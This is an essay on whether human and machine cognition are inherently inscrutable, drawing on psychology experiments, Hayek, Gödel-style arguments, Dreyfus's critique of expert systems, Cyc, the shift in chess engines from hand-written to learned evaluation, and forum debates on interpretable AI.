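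The bow-makers understood only some of these effects. Over 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start making them as young as three, but older men knew no more than younger ones and no one stood out as much more knowledgeable. Some features of the bows seemed to come from custom more than from attempts to improve performance. Yet the bows work very well, and hunters use them to supply most of the meat the Hadza eat. Interviews may understate what a craftsman knows from practice, as the Gothenburg team's complaint about tests would suggest. But these men had spent most of their lives with bows, so unfamiliar questions probably don't explain all their wrong predictions.

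### Zips, toilets and refrigerators

Users often fail to notice how little they understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. They taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and asked them to rate how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four items, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

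Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. General overconfidence cannot fully explain it, because people overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, extended the research to children between kindergarten and fourth grade. Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, gives the example of a refrigerator. Most people would say they understand how it works, but few could explain it step by step.

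One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes someone connecting a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants to know which buttons to press, not how radio waves work. Another is that people mistake what they could easily look up for what they already know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that this will get worse as search engines and AI make answers easier to get.

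Keil (2003) argues in *Folkscience* that people get by with a sketchy idea of how things work because they can also judge whom to rely on for the rest. This is sensible for someone using a refrigerator, but riskier for someone who changes a procedure because she wrongly believes she understands it.

### When people can do without understanding

To succeed with things they cannot explain, people seem to need frequent feedback that comes soon enough for them to connect it with what they did. The students saw a speed after every attempt, a hunter sees how his arrow flies, and a speaker who garbles a sentence gets a puzzled look.

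They also need several variants to choose from and must tend to keep the better ones. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that cumulative improvement requires only selective copying of successful solutions. A theory that discourages people from trying new variants leaves them less to select from, which may be why the written theories did so little to improve the wheels.

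Trial and error also requires that mistakes do little harm. If a student's wheel did not roll, the student earned less for that attempt and tried again. Engineers rely most on explicit descriptions where trial and error would kill people. For an airliner, they calculate loads in advance and break test pieces on the ground.

Finally, circumstances must not change much faster than people can adjust. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without knowing why it works may keep succeeding until the materials or the environment change, and then not know how to adapt it. It borrows Plato's example of a traveller who is better off knowing why a road leads to Larissa as well as which road it is. Markets are a partial exception. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things change, and he valued prices because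 they help people respond quickly to changes they know nothing about. But prices can do this only if customs such as paying for goods and keeping contracts stay fairly stable.

These conditions failed together when manioc came to Africa. Starting in the sixteenth century, Portuguese traders brought the plant over from South America, and it often reached people who did not know how to make it safe. They could not easily have worked out from the food itself how long to soak the roots, or why. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* notes that a person who finds a simple tool may be able to work out how someone made it, but that this is less plausible when the reasons for the steps are obscure.

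Suppose a cook boils cassava roots well but skips the soaking. Boiling removes much of the bitterness, and nobody may fall ill that evening. But small doses of cyanide can do their damage over weeks or longer, and by then it is hard to connect the illness with the cooking. Meanwhile, her neighbours see that she serves dinner days sooner and that her family looks healthy. If they copy her, they are choosing the method that seems best on the evidence they have, but it makes them less safe.

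The mistake may also be irreversible. People who live for weeks on badly processed bitter manioc and little protein can develop konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs. Outbreaks have often followed drought or war, when hungry families cut the processing short. Many African communities did develop or adopt effective ways of soaking and fermenting the root, so trial and error can eventually succeed, but people suffer terrible harm along the way. Chemists can now measure how much cyanide is left after each step and tell cooks which steps they must not shorten. The method could therefore be described all along, even though the cooks who inherited it could not have explained which steps were essential.

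## Is inscrutability what defines human cognition?

Chemists could explain the cassava recipe even though the cooks could not. Some people think human thought is different, and that it is human partly because it can't be explained. To defend this view, they would have to show that every mind as capable as ours must be inscrutable, that only human minds are, and that inscrutability helps explain what people can do. The last condition matters because a trait can be universal and unique to humans without being important. For example, all people have chins and almost no other animals do, but chins don't help explain how people think.

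The experiments on introspection cannot settle this, because they leave open what outsiders with instruments could find out.

### Can a brain explain a brain?

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on psychology, the economist Friedrich Hayek tried to prove that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations. He thought that explaining something means building a model of it in the brain, and that building a model is a kind of classification. He also thought that anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies. A machine that sorts planks by length, for example, must be able to respond differently to many lengths, though each plank has only one.

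More generally, suppose objects differ in n yes-or-no properties. Each object has at most n of them, but there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and a machine that distinguishes them all needs a different response to each. With 20 properties, it needs 1,048,576 responses. Hayek concluded that anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies, and therefore that a brain cannot explain anything as complex as itself.

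But Hayek measured the two sides in different units, counting an object's properties but a machine's possible responses. A panel of only 20 switches can represent every one of those million combinations. Hayek also pointed out that a calculating machine whose display stops at 999,999,999 cannot show how many different sums it can do, since 500,000,000 pairs of numbers add up to that one total. But anyone can quickly estimate the number of possible additions of two numbers (about 10¹⁸/4), and an engineer can describe how the machine adds without knowing that figure.

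A weaker version of the argument holds. One part of a brain cannot keep a separate record of every detail of the whole brain's current state, because the part has fewer possible states than the whole. But understanding how brains work doesn't require such a record.

Hayek himself thought that people could learn the general principle by which the brain works. He ruled out only an explanation detailed enough to predict particular thoughts from physical events. Similarly, physicists understand how waves form but will probably never predict the shape of one wave at one spot in the ocean. He considered the limit on waves practical and the limit on brains absolute, but even the absolute limit applied only to a human brain working alone. He allowed that a more complex brain might explain ours, and that people who knew the principle might build a machine that predicted what a brain would do. Lewis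 (2017) reads Hayek's main argument against reductionism as computational. That reading fits these exceptions, because extra capacity can overcome a limit caused by a lack of capacity.

Hayek also argued that nobody can fully explain one mental process without explaining all the others, because each gets its character from its relations to the rest. This is more plausible if a full explanation must be entirely physical, as he required. Psychologists seldom attempt such an explanation. Their experiments with converging lines, for instance, rely on what people already know about seeing. Hayek accepted that such knowledge lets us understand mental events and, to some extent, predict them.

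### Machines that contain their own description

Hayek also argued that a complete picture of the world would have to include the picture itself, which would have to include a picture of the picture, and so on for ever. Programmers know how to avoid this. An example is this instruction: Write out these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it reproduces the whole instruction. The quoted words do not need to contain a copy of themselves, because the person following the instruction writes them twice. Some computer programs print their own complete text in a similar way.

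In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine on paper that could build a copy of itself. It had a constructor that built whatever a tape described, a copier that duplicated tapes, and a controller. The tape described these three parts but not itself. The controller first had the constructor build a new machine from the tape, then had the copier duplicate the tape without interpreting it, and finally put the duplicate into the new machine. Living cells do something similar with DNA.

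Von Neumann's machine shows that a system can contain a complete description of itself without contradiction, but not that the system can understand the description. The machine's copier does not need to interpret the tape, and a person could carry a perfect scan of her own brain without learning anything from it. To understand the scan, she would have to be able to use it to predict or correct what her brain does. Computers can do a little of this, since a program can analyse its own text as well as print it. Von Neumann's machine therefore does not refute the claim that human self-understanding is impossible.

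The philosopher Colin McGinn located the limit in people's concepts instead of their capacity. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for instance, will never understand electrons. He argued that people are similarly closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We know our experiences through introspection and nerve cells through observation, and neither method gives access to both. He thought that theorising from observations of the brain would only ever produce more physical concepts. In his view, the missing property was natural but beyond our understanding.

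Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys do not understand questions about electrons, whereas people understand questions about consciousness. This weakens the comparison with monkeys, although people can understand a question they will never be able to answer. McGinn's argument is also too narrow to show that human cognition is inscrutable. Even if he is right, scientists might still explain every step by which a woman recognises her aunt, without knowing why seeing her feels like anything.

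### A question rigged against you

Charlesworth (2014) makes a more rigorous argument in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*. It concerns whether a computer program will ever stop, which can be extremely difficult to work out. For example, a short program can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and stop if it finds any. Pierre de Fermat claimed in 1637 that there are none, and mathematicians took over 350 years to prove it.

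Suppose a program, S, is designed to predict whether other programs stop. Charlesworth's proof uses a second program, P, which runs S on P itself and then does the opposite of what S predicts. P runs for ever if S predicts that it will stop, and stops if S predicts that it will run for ever. If S never produces a prediction, P waits for ever. S therefore either gets P wrong or gives no answer. Anyone who understands S well enough to prove how it handles P can work out whether P stops, and can also prove that S will not.

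Now suppose that S is an exact simulation of the person studying it. She cannot outdo an exact simulation of herself, so she cannot understand S that well. To derive a limit on self-knowledge from this, Charlesworth needs another premise, which he calls Knuth's Thesis after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. The thesis is that fully understanding something in nature requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Charlesworth takes no position on whether this is true.

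His standard of understanding is also very high. For every program on which S gives a verdict, the person must be able to prove whether the verdict is wrong. To understand a simulation of Fermat in this sense, she would have to prove Fermat's theorem. A psychologist would not need to prove it to learn why Fermat believed it. Charlesworth notes that the requirement could be greatly reduced, and his proof relies only on the program that does the opposite of S's verdict. But with the reduced requirement, the theorem shows only that people cannot prove in advance how they will answer a question designed to make any answer they give wrong. He accepts that the theorem seems to restrict only this deductive kind of self-understanding. It does not prevent one person from understanding another, and it applies to artificial agents as much as to people.

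Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem is a more popular source of such arguments. According to the blog post *but our brain can’t understand the picture* (2020), Hayek saw the mind's inability to explain itself as a generalised case of the theorem. In a March 2026 preprint, *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng uses the theorem to argue that large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, cannot explain themselves. Cheng interprets it as showing that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself.

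Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove, not what it can describe. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and a computer can check each derivation. If such a system is consistent and can express enough arithmetic, there are arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's argument depends on the system's ability to describe itself. He gave every formula and proof a code number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers, and then constructed a statement that in effect means "this statement cannot be proved in this system". Mathematicians can often prove in a stronger system what a weaker one leaves undecided. Ordinary set theory, for example, proves that elementary arithmetic is consistent.

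The theorem covers only consistent systems, and both people and LLMs contradict themselves. Even careful mathematicians make mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later. Charlesworth reports that Douglas Hofstadter wrote a book on the idea that we cannot understand our own minds, but called this idea only a metaphorical analogue of Gödel's theorem.

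Cheng adds that people and LLMs cannot solve the problem together, since neither can fully explain itself. But each might still explain the other, just as two people who cannot see their own faces can describe each other's. He also objects that if a larger system explained an LLM, something would then have to explain the larger system. If people can test the explanation themselves, though, they do not need to understand the system that produced it.

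### Unpredictable or incomprehensible?

Thomson and colleagues are more tentative, suggesting that opacity may be intrinsic to intelligent decision-making. They doubt that any theory will explain individual human decisions within a reasonable time, and suggest that none may ever do so, because the brain may be chaotic like the weather. In a chaotic system, the error in any forecast grows exponentially.

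But people can understand a chaotic system. A schoolchild can apply the rule x → 4x(1 − x), which turns any number between 0 and 1 into a number in the same range. When the rule is applied repeatedly, though, a small error in the starting number doubles at each step on average. Since 2³⁰ is just over a billion, an error of one part in a billion ruins the forecast after about 30 steps. If brains behave like this, scientists may still find out how a person thinks, even though nobody will be able to predict her thoughts far ahead.

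In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the human neurocognitive system is too complex for anyone to model or emulate perfectly. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. Most arguments for an inscrutable mind similarly either describe practical obstacles or prove limits much narrower than their conclusion.

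### Four reasons to expect an explanation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the race to build superhuman AI, think intelligence is understandable in principle. They give four reasons in *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Claims that something is beyond explanation have usually turned out wrong. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin said that biologists were returning to the idea of a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. This history is a good reason to distrust the feeling that something can't be explained, but it is not a reason to doubt proofs of impossibility, some of which have held up very well. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will stop, and nobody expects anyone to find a way around this result.

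They also argue that intelligence is too regular to be inexplicable. Fire burns in similar ways in many places and turned out to have a common explanation, whereas last week's lottery numbers have no deeper pattern to discover. Human intelligence is regular in a similar way, since roughly the same genes that gave people brains for chipping handaxes also let them build nuclear reactors. If people had needed a new brain area for each invention, there might have been no general principles to find.

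Their third reason is that human behaviour has structure that science has not yet captured. Your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal model of a brain can. Some patients with amnesia repeat the same joke word for word, which suggests that the same process produces it each time. However, a mother's skill is tacit, so it is stronger evidence that a pattern exists than that anyone can write it down.

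Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares point to past progress. People once had only a vague idea of why "my neighbour is a witch" is a worse explanation than a set of equations, even though it sounds simpler. One modern answer is that the better hypothesis H is the one that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of a precise statement of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of what must be added to reproduce the data D. Witchcraft is short to state in English but hardly shortens the description of what happened. This is an impressive result about how one ought to compare hypotheses, but it does not show that brains compare them that way. They also mention Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers wrote it by hand, so engineers can inspect any piece of its code and find out what it does.

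A critic can accept all this and still doubt that anyone will understand a particular mind. The regularity of intelligence might come from a simple learning procedure, such as the rule for adjusting a network's weights. If that procedure absorbs millions of facts about a messy world, the result may have no short description. Scientists would then know how minds learn without knowing much about what any one of them has learned. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this, saying that an LLM may have no complete short description because it may produce one kind of behaviour through machinery in a thousand places. They compare it to a burning log. People understand fire, but they may never be able to predict which fragment will become the first ember to float away. That seems right, and close to what Hayek thought about brains. Whether this kind of understanding is enough depends on whether one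 needs to know how minds work in general or predict what a particular mind will do.

### A worm with 302 neurons

Scientists also struggle to explain animals much simpler than humans. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and its hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published a map of nearly all the connections between them. Biologists have since explained parts of the worm's behaviour, such as how it backs away from a touch on the head, but they still cannot derive everything it does from the map.

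The map leaves out how strong the connections are and whether they excite or inhibit the next cell. Some signals also bypass the connections and travel as chemicals that spread between cells. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one by one and recorded how others responded. The signals often spread in ways the wiring did not predict.

If people are inscrutable because scientists cannot yet explain them, then the worm is inscrutable too. But if scientists only need more time and better measurements to explain the worm, the same may be true of people.

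Trained neural networks are an even clearer counterexample. Engineers can rerun a network on the same input and change one weight at a time, which no neuroscientist can do with the connections in a human brain, yet they still struggle to understand it. So some inscrutable systems are not human, and many of these are not especially intelligent.

### Does inscrutability make anyone cleverer?

Cheng claims that the valuable abilities of LLMs are precisely the ones that nobody can capture in human-readable rules. If such rules could describe an LLM completely, he argues, they would amount to an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules collected from human specialists. Since expert systems have turned out to be weaker than LLMs, he concludes that no such rules can exist. But that experience shows only that the rules people managed to write down were weaker. Rules that researchers worked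 out by studying a trained network might be much better, even if there were far too many for anyone to read.

Cheng also argues that such rules are impossible, because language consists of separate words and rules and so cannot capture variables that depend on one another continuously. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on how hard he has pushed. Yet the planets all pull on one another at once, and astronomers use equations to predict eclipses centuries ahead. Cook Ding could not have used such equations while cutting up an ox, but that is Polanyi's point about the cyclist.

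Inscrutability is also neither necessary nor sufficient for ability. Deep Blue was brilliant at chess, and its makers understood how it worked. When Wu and Zhang retrained their face-classifying network on random labels, it was presumably about as hard to interpret as before, but it did no better than guessing.

More plausibly, complexity explains both what human cognition can do and why it is inscrutable. Recognising thousands of faces may require a great many interacting parts, which make a system hard to understand. If so, inscrutability is a side effect of the complexity that makes recognition possible. A scientist who explained how a woman recognises her aunt would not make her any worse at it.

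### People who ask for reasons

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue instead, in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), that human thought is distinctive because people give reasons for what they think and do, and ask others for theirs. They accept that people cannot observe most of their own thinking. In their view, even reasoning depends on intuitions about which reasons are good, and people do not know where those intuitions come from. They think reasoning evolved mainly because it helps people justify themselves, persuade others and judge whether to be persuaded.

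This would explain why people often argue carelessly for their own opinions but examine other people's arguments closely. In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier tested this with a trick like the switched photographs. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments, then judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, though one was their own. More than half of those who did not notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so if their original answer had been wrong.

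If Mercier and Sperber are right, people should reason better when they can argue with each other. In a 1998 study, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Only about one in ten students solved it alone, but about three-quarters of small groups did. Groups are more likely to include someone who knows the answer, which could explain some of the difference. But that person still has to convince the others, and some groups solved the puzzle even though none of their members had solved it alone.

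Reason-giving explains more about human success than inscrutability does, because it helps people find and correct mistakes they would miss alone. The case that it defines human cognition is weaker, because although no other animal is known to argue, LLMs now give reasons for their answers too. The reasons people give to justify a decision also may not be what caused it. A surgeon may have forgotten why she first chose one operation over another, or may never have known. Her colleagues can still ask her to defend the choice, check her reasons against the patient's scans, and stop her if her reasons are bad.

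## Are models built from explicit parts more machine-like than human thinking?

Surgeons can defend their decisions with reasons, but an experienced surgeon does not operate by working through a list of them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his famous argument against rule-based AI on observations like this one. He argued that only beginners follow rules, so a computer programmed with rules would perform like a beginner, only much faster.

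He and his brother Stuart described how people stop relying on rules as they gain skill in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, an essay from about 1997. A learner driver changes into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour, a rule she can follow without any experience. After some practice, she changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing, which she can only learn to recognize by hearing it. Later she notices so many things that she must choose a goal, such as getting there quickly, to know which of them matter. A proficient driver who takes a wet bend too fast feels it at once but still has to work out what to do, while an expert slows down without having to think about it.

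The Dreyfus brothers claimed that experts do not follow rules even unconsciously, and that an expert who has to state his rules recalls the ones he learned at school. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of rule-based programs, thought that experts still follow rules but no longer notice them, as when people tie their shoes. Yet he found the rules hard to collect. When he suggested one to a specialist, the specialist would agree that it was true, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients would know it was not. Feigenbaum feared that knowledge would turn into "ten thousand special cases". The brothers thought expertise did consist of special cases, and cited an estimate that a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position.

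To test this, Stuart Dreyfus had the chess master Julio Kaplan add numbers read out at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own. The experiment suggests that a strong player can choose good moves without much deliberate calculation. But it involved only one player, and it cannot show that his brain followed no rules, because adding might not interfere with rules followed unconsciously.

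The psychologist Fernand Gobet objected that the theory conflicts with the data on experts. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) replied that he had caricatured the theory, which allows experts to deliberate when they are unsure. Deliberation seems to matter even for grandmasters. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters made more serious mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones.

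In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus raised a deeper objection to explicit parts. He thought that people perceive the whole first and interpret the details in its light. Someone who sees a haze on an apple takes it for dust if she thinks the apple is wax and for moisture if she thinks it is fresh. A computer, he wrote, must take up each piece of information explicitly or not at all. He concluded that only beings with bodies could recognise patterns as people do, and said that nobody knew how to begin building a versatile machine that would type what people dictated to it. Phones now do this with neural networks and no body, so his objection has held up much better for hand-written rules than for machines in general.

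### Thirty million statements

In the 1970s, a team at Stanford built MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, to recommend antibiotics using several hundred rules. One rule was roughly that if a bacterium is round, grows in clumps and keeps a certain violet stain, it is probably a staphylococcus. A doctor could ask why the program needed a test result, and MYCIN would display the rule it was evaluating.

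The Dreyfus brothers claimed that expert systems never match the experts who supply their rules. The expert system MYCIN seems to be a counterexample. In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues had eight specialists rate treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who had recommended them. They found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best of five faculty specialists. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better, but it performed above a beginner's level.

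MYCIN contained no knowledge outside its field, not even the fact that patients are people. In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to give computers common sense. Wolfram (2023) explains in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat planned to write knowledge as statements of logic and have a computer combine them to derive conclusions.

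General statements save a great deal of writing. Suppose the staff want Cyc to know facts like "no mouse is a moose" for 10,000 groups of living things. Writing a separate statement for each pair of groups would take about 50 million statements. Instead, the staff can enter 10,000 statements, each placing one group in the tree of life, and add a rule that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other. The computer can then derive the facts about each pair.

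Most everyday knowledge has exceptions. Tyres are usually black, but a muddy tyre looks brown and some bicycles have white ones. A computer needs another statement for each exception, and then has to find the few relevant ones among millions. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, also by the Dreyfus brothers, concludes that rules and features cannot capture the understanding people use to cope with ordinary things.

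*Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes figures from Yuxi Liu's history of the project. Cyc grew to about 30 million statements and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, or roughly 15,000 statements per person-year. Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading. Liu concludes that this never happened, despite repeated predictions that it was about to.

Cyc had some practical use. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, a computer scientist who worked on the project says that techniques rooted in it have touched most people's lives. The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to look for candidates for clinical studies. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), doctors were supposed to get a clear chain of logical reasoning for each patient the system selected.

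Such a chain lets a person understand a single answer, but not Cyc as a whole. Reading all of its statements at one a second, eight hours a day, would take almost three years, and the reader would still not know how they interact. By Selbst and Barocas's standard, Cyc was inscrutable too. Its failure shows that common sense is hard to write down by hand, not that it has no explicit form.

### How chess programs judge a position

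Chess offers a cleaner comparison, because programmers have replaced one explicit part of a program with a learned one and measured the difference. The main parts of a chess program are usually a search, which works through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation, which scores the position at the end of each line of play.

In a hand-written chess evaluation, the score is a sum of terms that a player would recognise. Suppose, using invented weights, that White is a pawn down (−1.00) but has two bishops against a bishop and a knight (+0.50), a rook on an open file (+0.25) and a safer king (+0.40). The score is +0.15, slightly in White's favour, and a player can see why from the terms.

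The search then assumes that each side will choose its best move. If one move allows replies that lead to +0.60 or −0.80, the opponent will choose −0.80, so the move is worth −0.80. If another move allows only replies that lead to +0.15 or +0.30, it is worth +0.15, and the program plays it.

Deep Blue worked on these principles, though its evaluation had about 8,000 features. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), partly credit its 1997 victory to this complex evaluation and to its fast, specialised chips. Campbell told AI Business (*25 Years Ago Today*) that after losing to Kasparov in 1996, the team added a lot more knowledge of what makes a position good or bad.

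The AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero in 2017 and gave it no such knowledge, not even the value of a bishop. Given a position, AlphaZero's network suggests moves to search and produces a number v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The program played against itself, and after each game the training procedure adjusted the weights to reduce (z − v)², where z was the game's result. After about nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs with a hand-written evaluation. It won 155, lost six and drew the rest, although it examined only about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined about 60 million.

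The match cannot show how much of this was due to the learned evaluation, because the two programs also searched differently and ran on different hardware. Stockfish's developers provided a better test on 6 August 2020, when they added a neural network that could replace the hand-written evaluation while the program kept its usual type of search. The network had learned from millions of positions that a program had scored by searching to a moderate depth, so it could anticipate some of what a search would find.

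Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network version won 24,193 of 60,000 fast games against the hand-written version, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a gain of about 93 Elo points. A player who is d Elo points stronger can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, which is 63% in this case. In 40,000 longer games on more processors, the gain was about 89 points. The network version made these gains even though it examined only half as many positions a second, as Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

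The developers kept the old evaluation for another three years, partly because they hoped it would give them ideas for improving the network, but it didn't. They removed it in July 2023, explaining in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) that it was "probably the best of its class" but no longer important to the program's strength. It made up about a quarter of the code. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first version without it. The old evaluation is estimated in the project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, to be about 250 rating points weaker than the network, a gap at which the network version would score about 81% against it.

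Stockfish's developers still contribute chess knowledge by choosing the network's inputs, though training determines how the network uses them. Stockfish 18 added inputs that indicate which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, added inputs for pairs of pawns.

DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had the same mixture of explicit and learned parts. An engineer can print the moves it searched, and a Go player can follow them. But the rating of each line of play depends on a number from the network, which reflects a huge number of past games and comes with no reasons, so the printout omits much of what a student would want to know. Human masters have the same difficulty when they explain a move by reciting variations and then say that the final position "looks better". It may become possible to express such judgements, because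 researchers have since taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's concepts.

### Was inscrutability avoidable?

If hand-written knowledge lost even in chess, which has fixed rules and only 64 squares, one might expect it to lose everywhere. Between 2022 and 2025, writers on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, argued about whether anyone could have built capable AI without "giant inscrutable matrices", their term for the huge tables of weights inside a network. Yudkowsky and others had suggested that researchers look for something easier to understand.

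Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked in a comment on Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) where such a system would store the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers wrote it into the source code, they would also have to write in everything else the system needs to know, and the code would become extremely complicated, as Cyc did. Otherwise, the code must define an algorithm that learns such facts. That algorithm could be short and clear, but the model it produces could still be hard to understand. The algorithm that trained GPT-3 was also short and clear, and it produced an LLM with 175 billion weights.

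Byrnes's dilemma shows that a readable learning algorithm is not enough to make an AI system transparent. It leaves open whether a learning algorithm could store facts in a form people can look up, so that an engineer could find and correct what the system has learned about tyres.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn doubts that building models from explicit parts would make them much easier to understand. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) argues that networks are hard to understand because of what they learn, not because they consist of matrices. People write about everything, real or imaginary, so any model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would need an equally complicated picture of the world. 1a3orn adds that matrices are easier to study than brains, whose cells fire at different times and whose connections are hard to measure. Johannes Kepler found his laws of planetary motion in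 Tycho Brahe's vast tables of planetary positions, though an astronomer in 1600 might have despaired of making sense of them.

The subject matter probably explains why such a model has to be large, but size is only part of the problem. Two equally large and accurate models could still differ in how easily people could navigate them, just as a telephone directory is easier to use when its entries are sorted by name than when they are shuffled. Kepler found simple laws behind tables of planetary observations, but that does not show that every table has laws as simple.

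Wentworth, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), disputes the idea that explicit models are readable. His example is a small causal model in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The model seems clear only because of its labels. If someone replaced "rain" and the other labels with random strings of letters, the program would make exactly the same calculations. Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that the part labelled "rain" tracks rain, and finding out what it does track is the same problem researchers face with a unit in a neural network. Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), had already questioned the common assertion that simple linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

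A later review on the same page as Wentworth's essay argues that the essay's title overstates the case. If an explicit model needs five unlabelled numbers for a job and a network needs 5,000, the explicit model is easier to understand. If the explicit model needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, neither is easy to understand. Labels also have some value. Whoever built the pavement model presumably connected "rain" to a rain gauge, which is a reason to trust the label. Nobody has made that connection for parts that a program creates, so the advantage disappears when people cannot write the model by hand.

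In his own essay, Wyeth expects that a short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would become very complicated as it learned. He cites Shane Legg's 2006 proof that a program able to learn to predict every sequence of 0s and 1s up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. The complexity of a sequence here means the length of the shortest program that prints it.

The proof uses the same trick as Charlesworth's program, which does the opposite of what S predicts. For any predictor, we can write a program that runs it and prints 1 when it predicts 0 and 0 when it predicts 1, so the predictor gets every digit wrong. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence it prints is hardly more complex than the predictor. A simple predictor must therefore fail on some fairly simple sequence.

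The theorem rules out a simple program that can learn everything, but its proof relies on a sequence constructed to defeat one particular predictor, and tyres do not behave like that. A complex description can also be well organised. Still, the theorem suggests that nobody should expect a powerful learner to stay as short as the code it started from. Wyeth also warns that an elegant algorithm would not necessarily be safe, because safety depends on what it optimises. One commenter on his essay added that understanding a system well often tells people only how it will kill them.

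Others replied that engineers make a complex thing secure by restricting how they build it, not by building it however they like and inspecting it afterwards. For example, a programmer can be certain that a program will stop by using only loops that run a fixed number of times. Without that restriction, she might write a loop that halves a number if it is even, multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, the loop gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Computers have confirmed that it stops for every starting number up to 2⁷¹, but no mathematician has proved that it always stops.

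This is a strong reply, because the programmer can be sure of the property she wants without understanding everything else about the program. But she has to know which property she wants and how to guarantee it, and nobody has defined "never misleads its users" as exactly as "always stops". Several researchers have proposed building AI around explicit models of the world, partly for this reason. The dispute gives good reason to think that capable systems must contain a great deal of detail, but nobody in it has shown that the detail must take the form of unlabelled weights.

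### Is "machine-like" the right word?

If "machine-like" means "built from explicit parts", people have produced many of the most machine-like models through their own thinking. Isaac Newton stated a law of gravitation in a handful of terms, and legislators write tax codes full of numbered conditions. The Dreyfus brothers complained that courts also insist on explicit reasons. A ballistics expert who said only that he had seen thousands of bullets and was certain about this one would not persuade a jury, so he has to describe individual marks and the principles that connect them to the gun. The brothers considered this a loss of expertise, but a jury cannot tell whether a feeling of certainty is justified, and the marks at least give the other side something to challenge.

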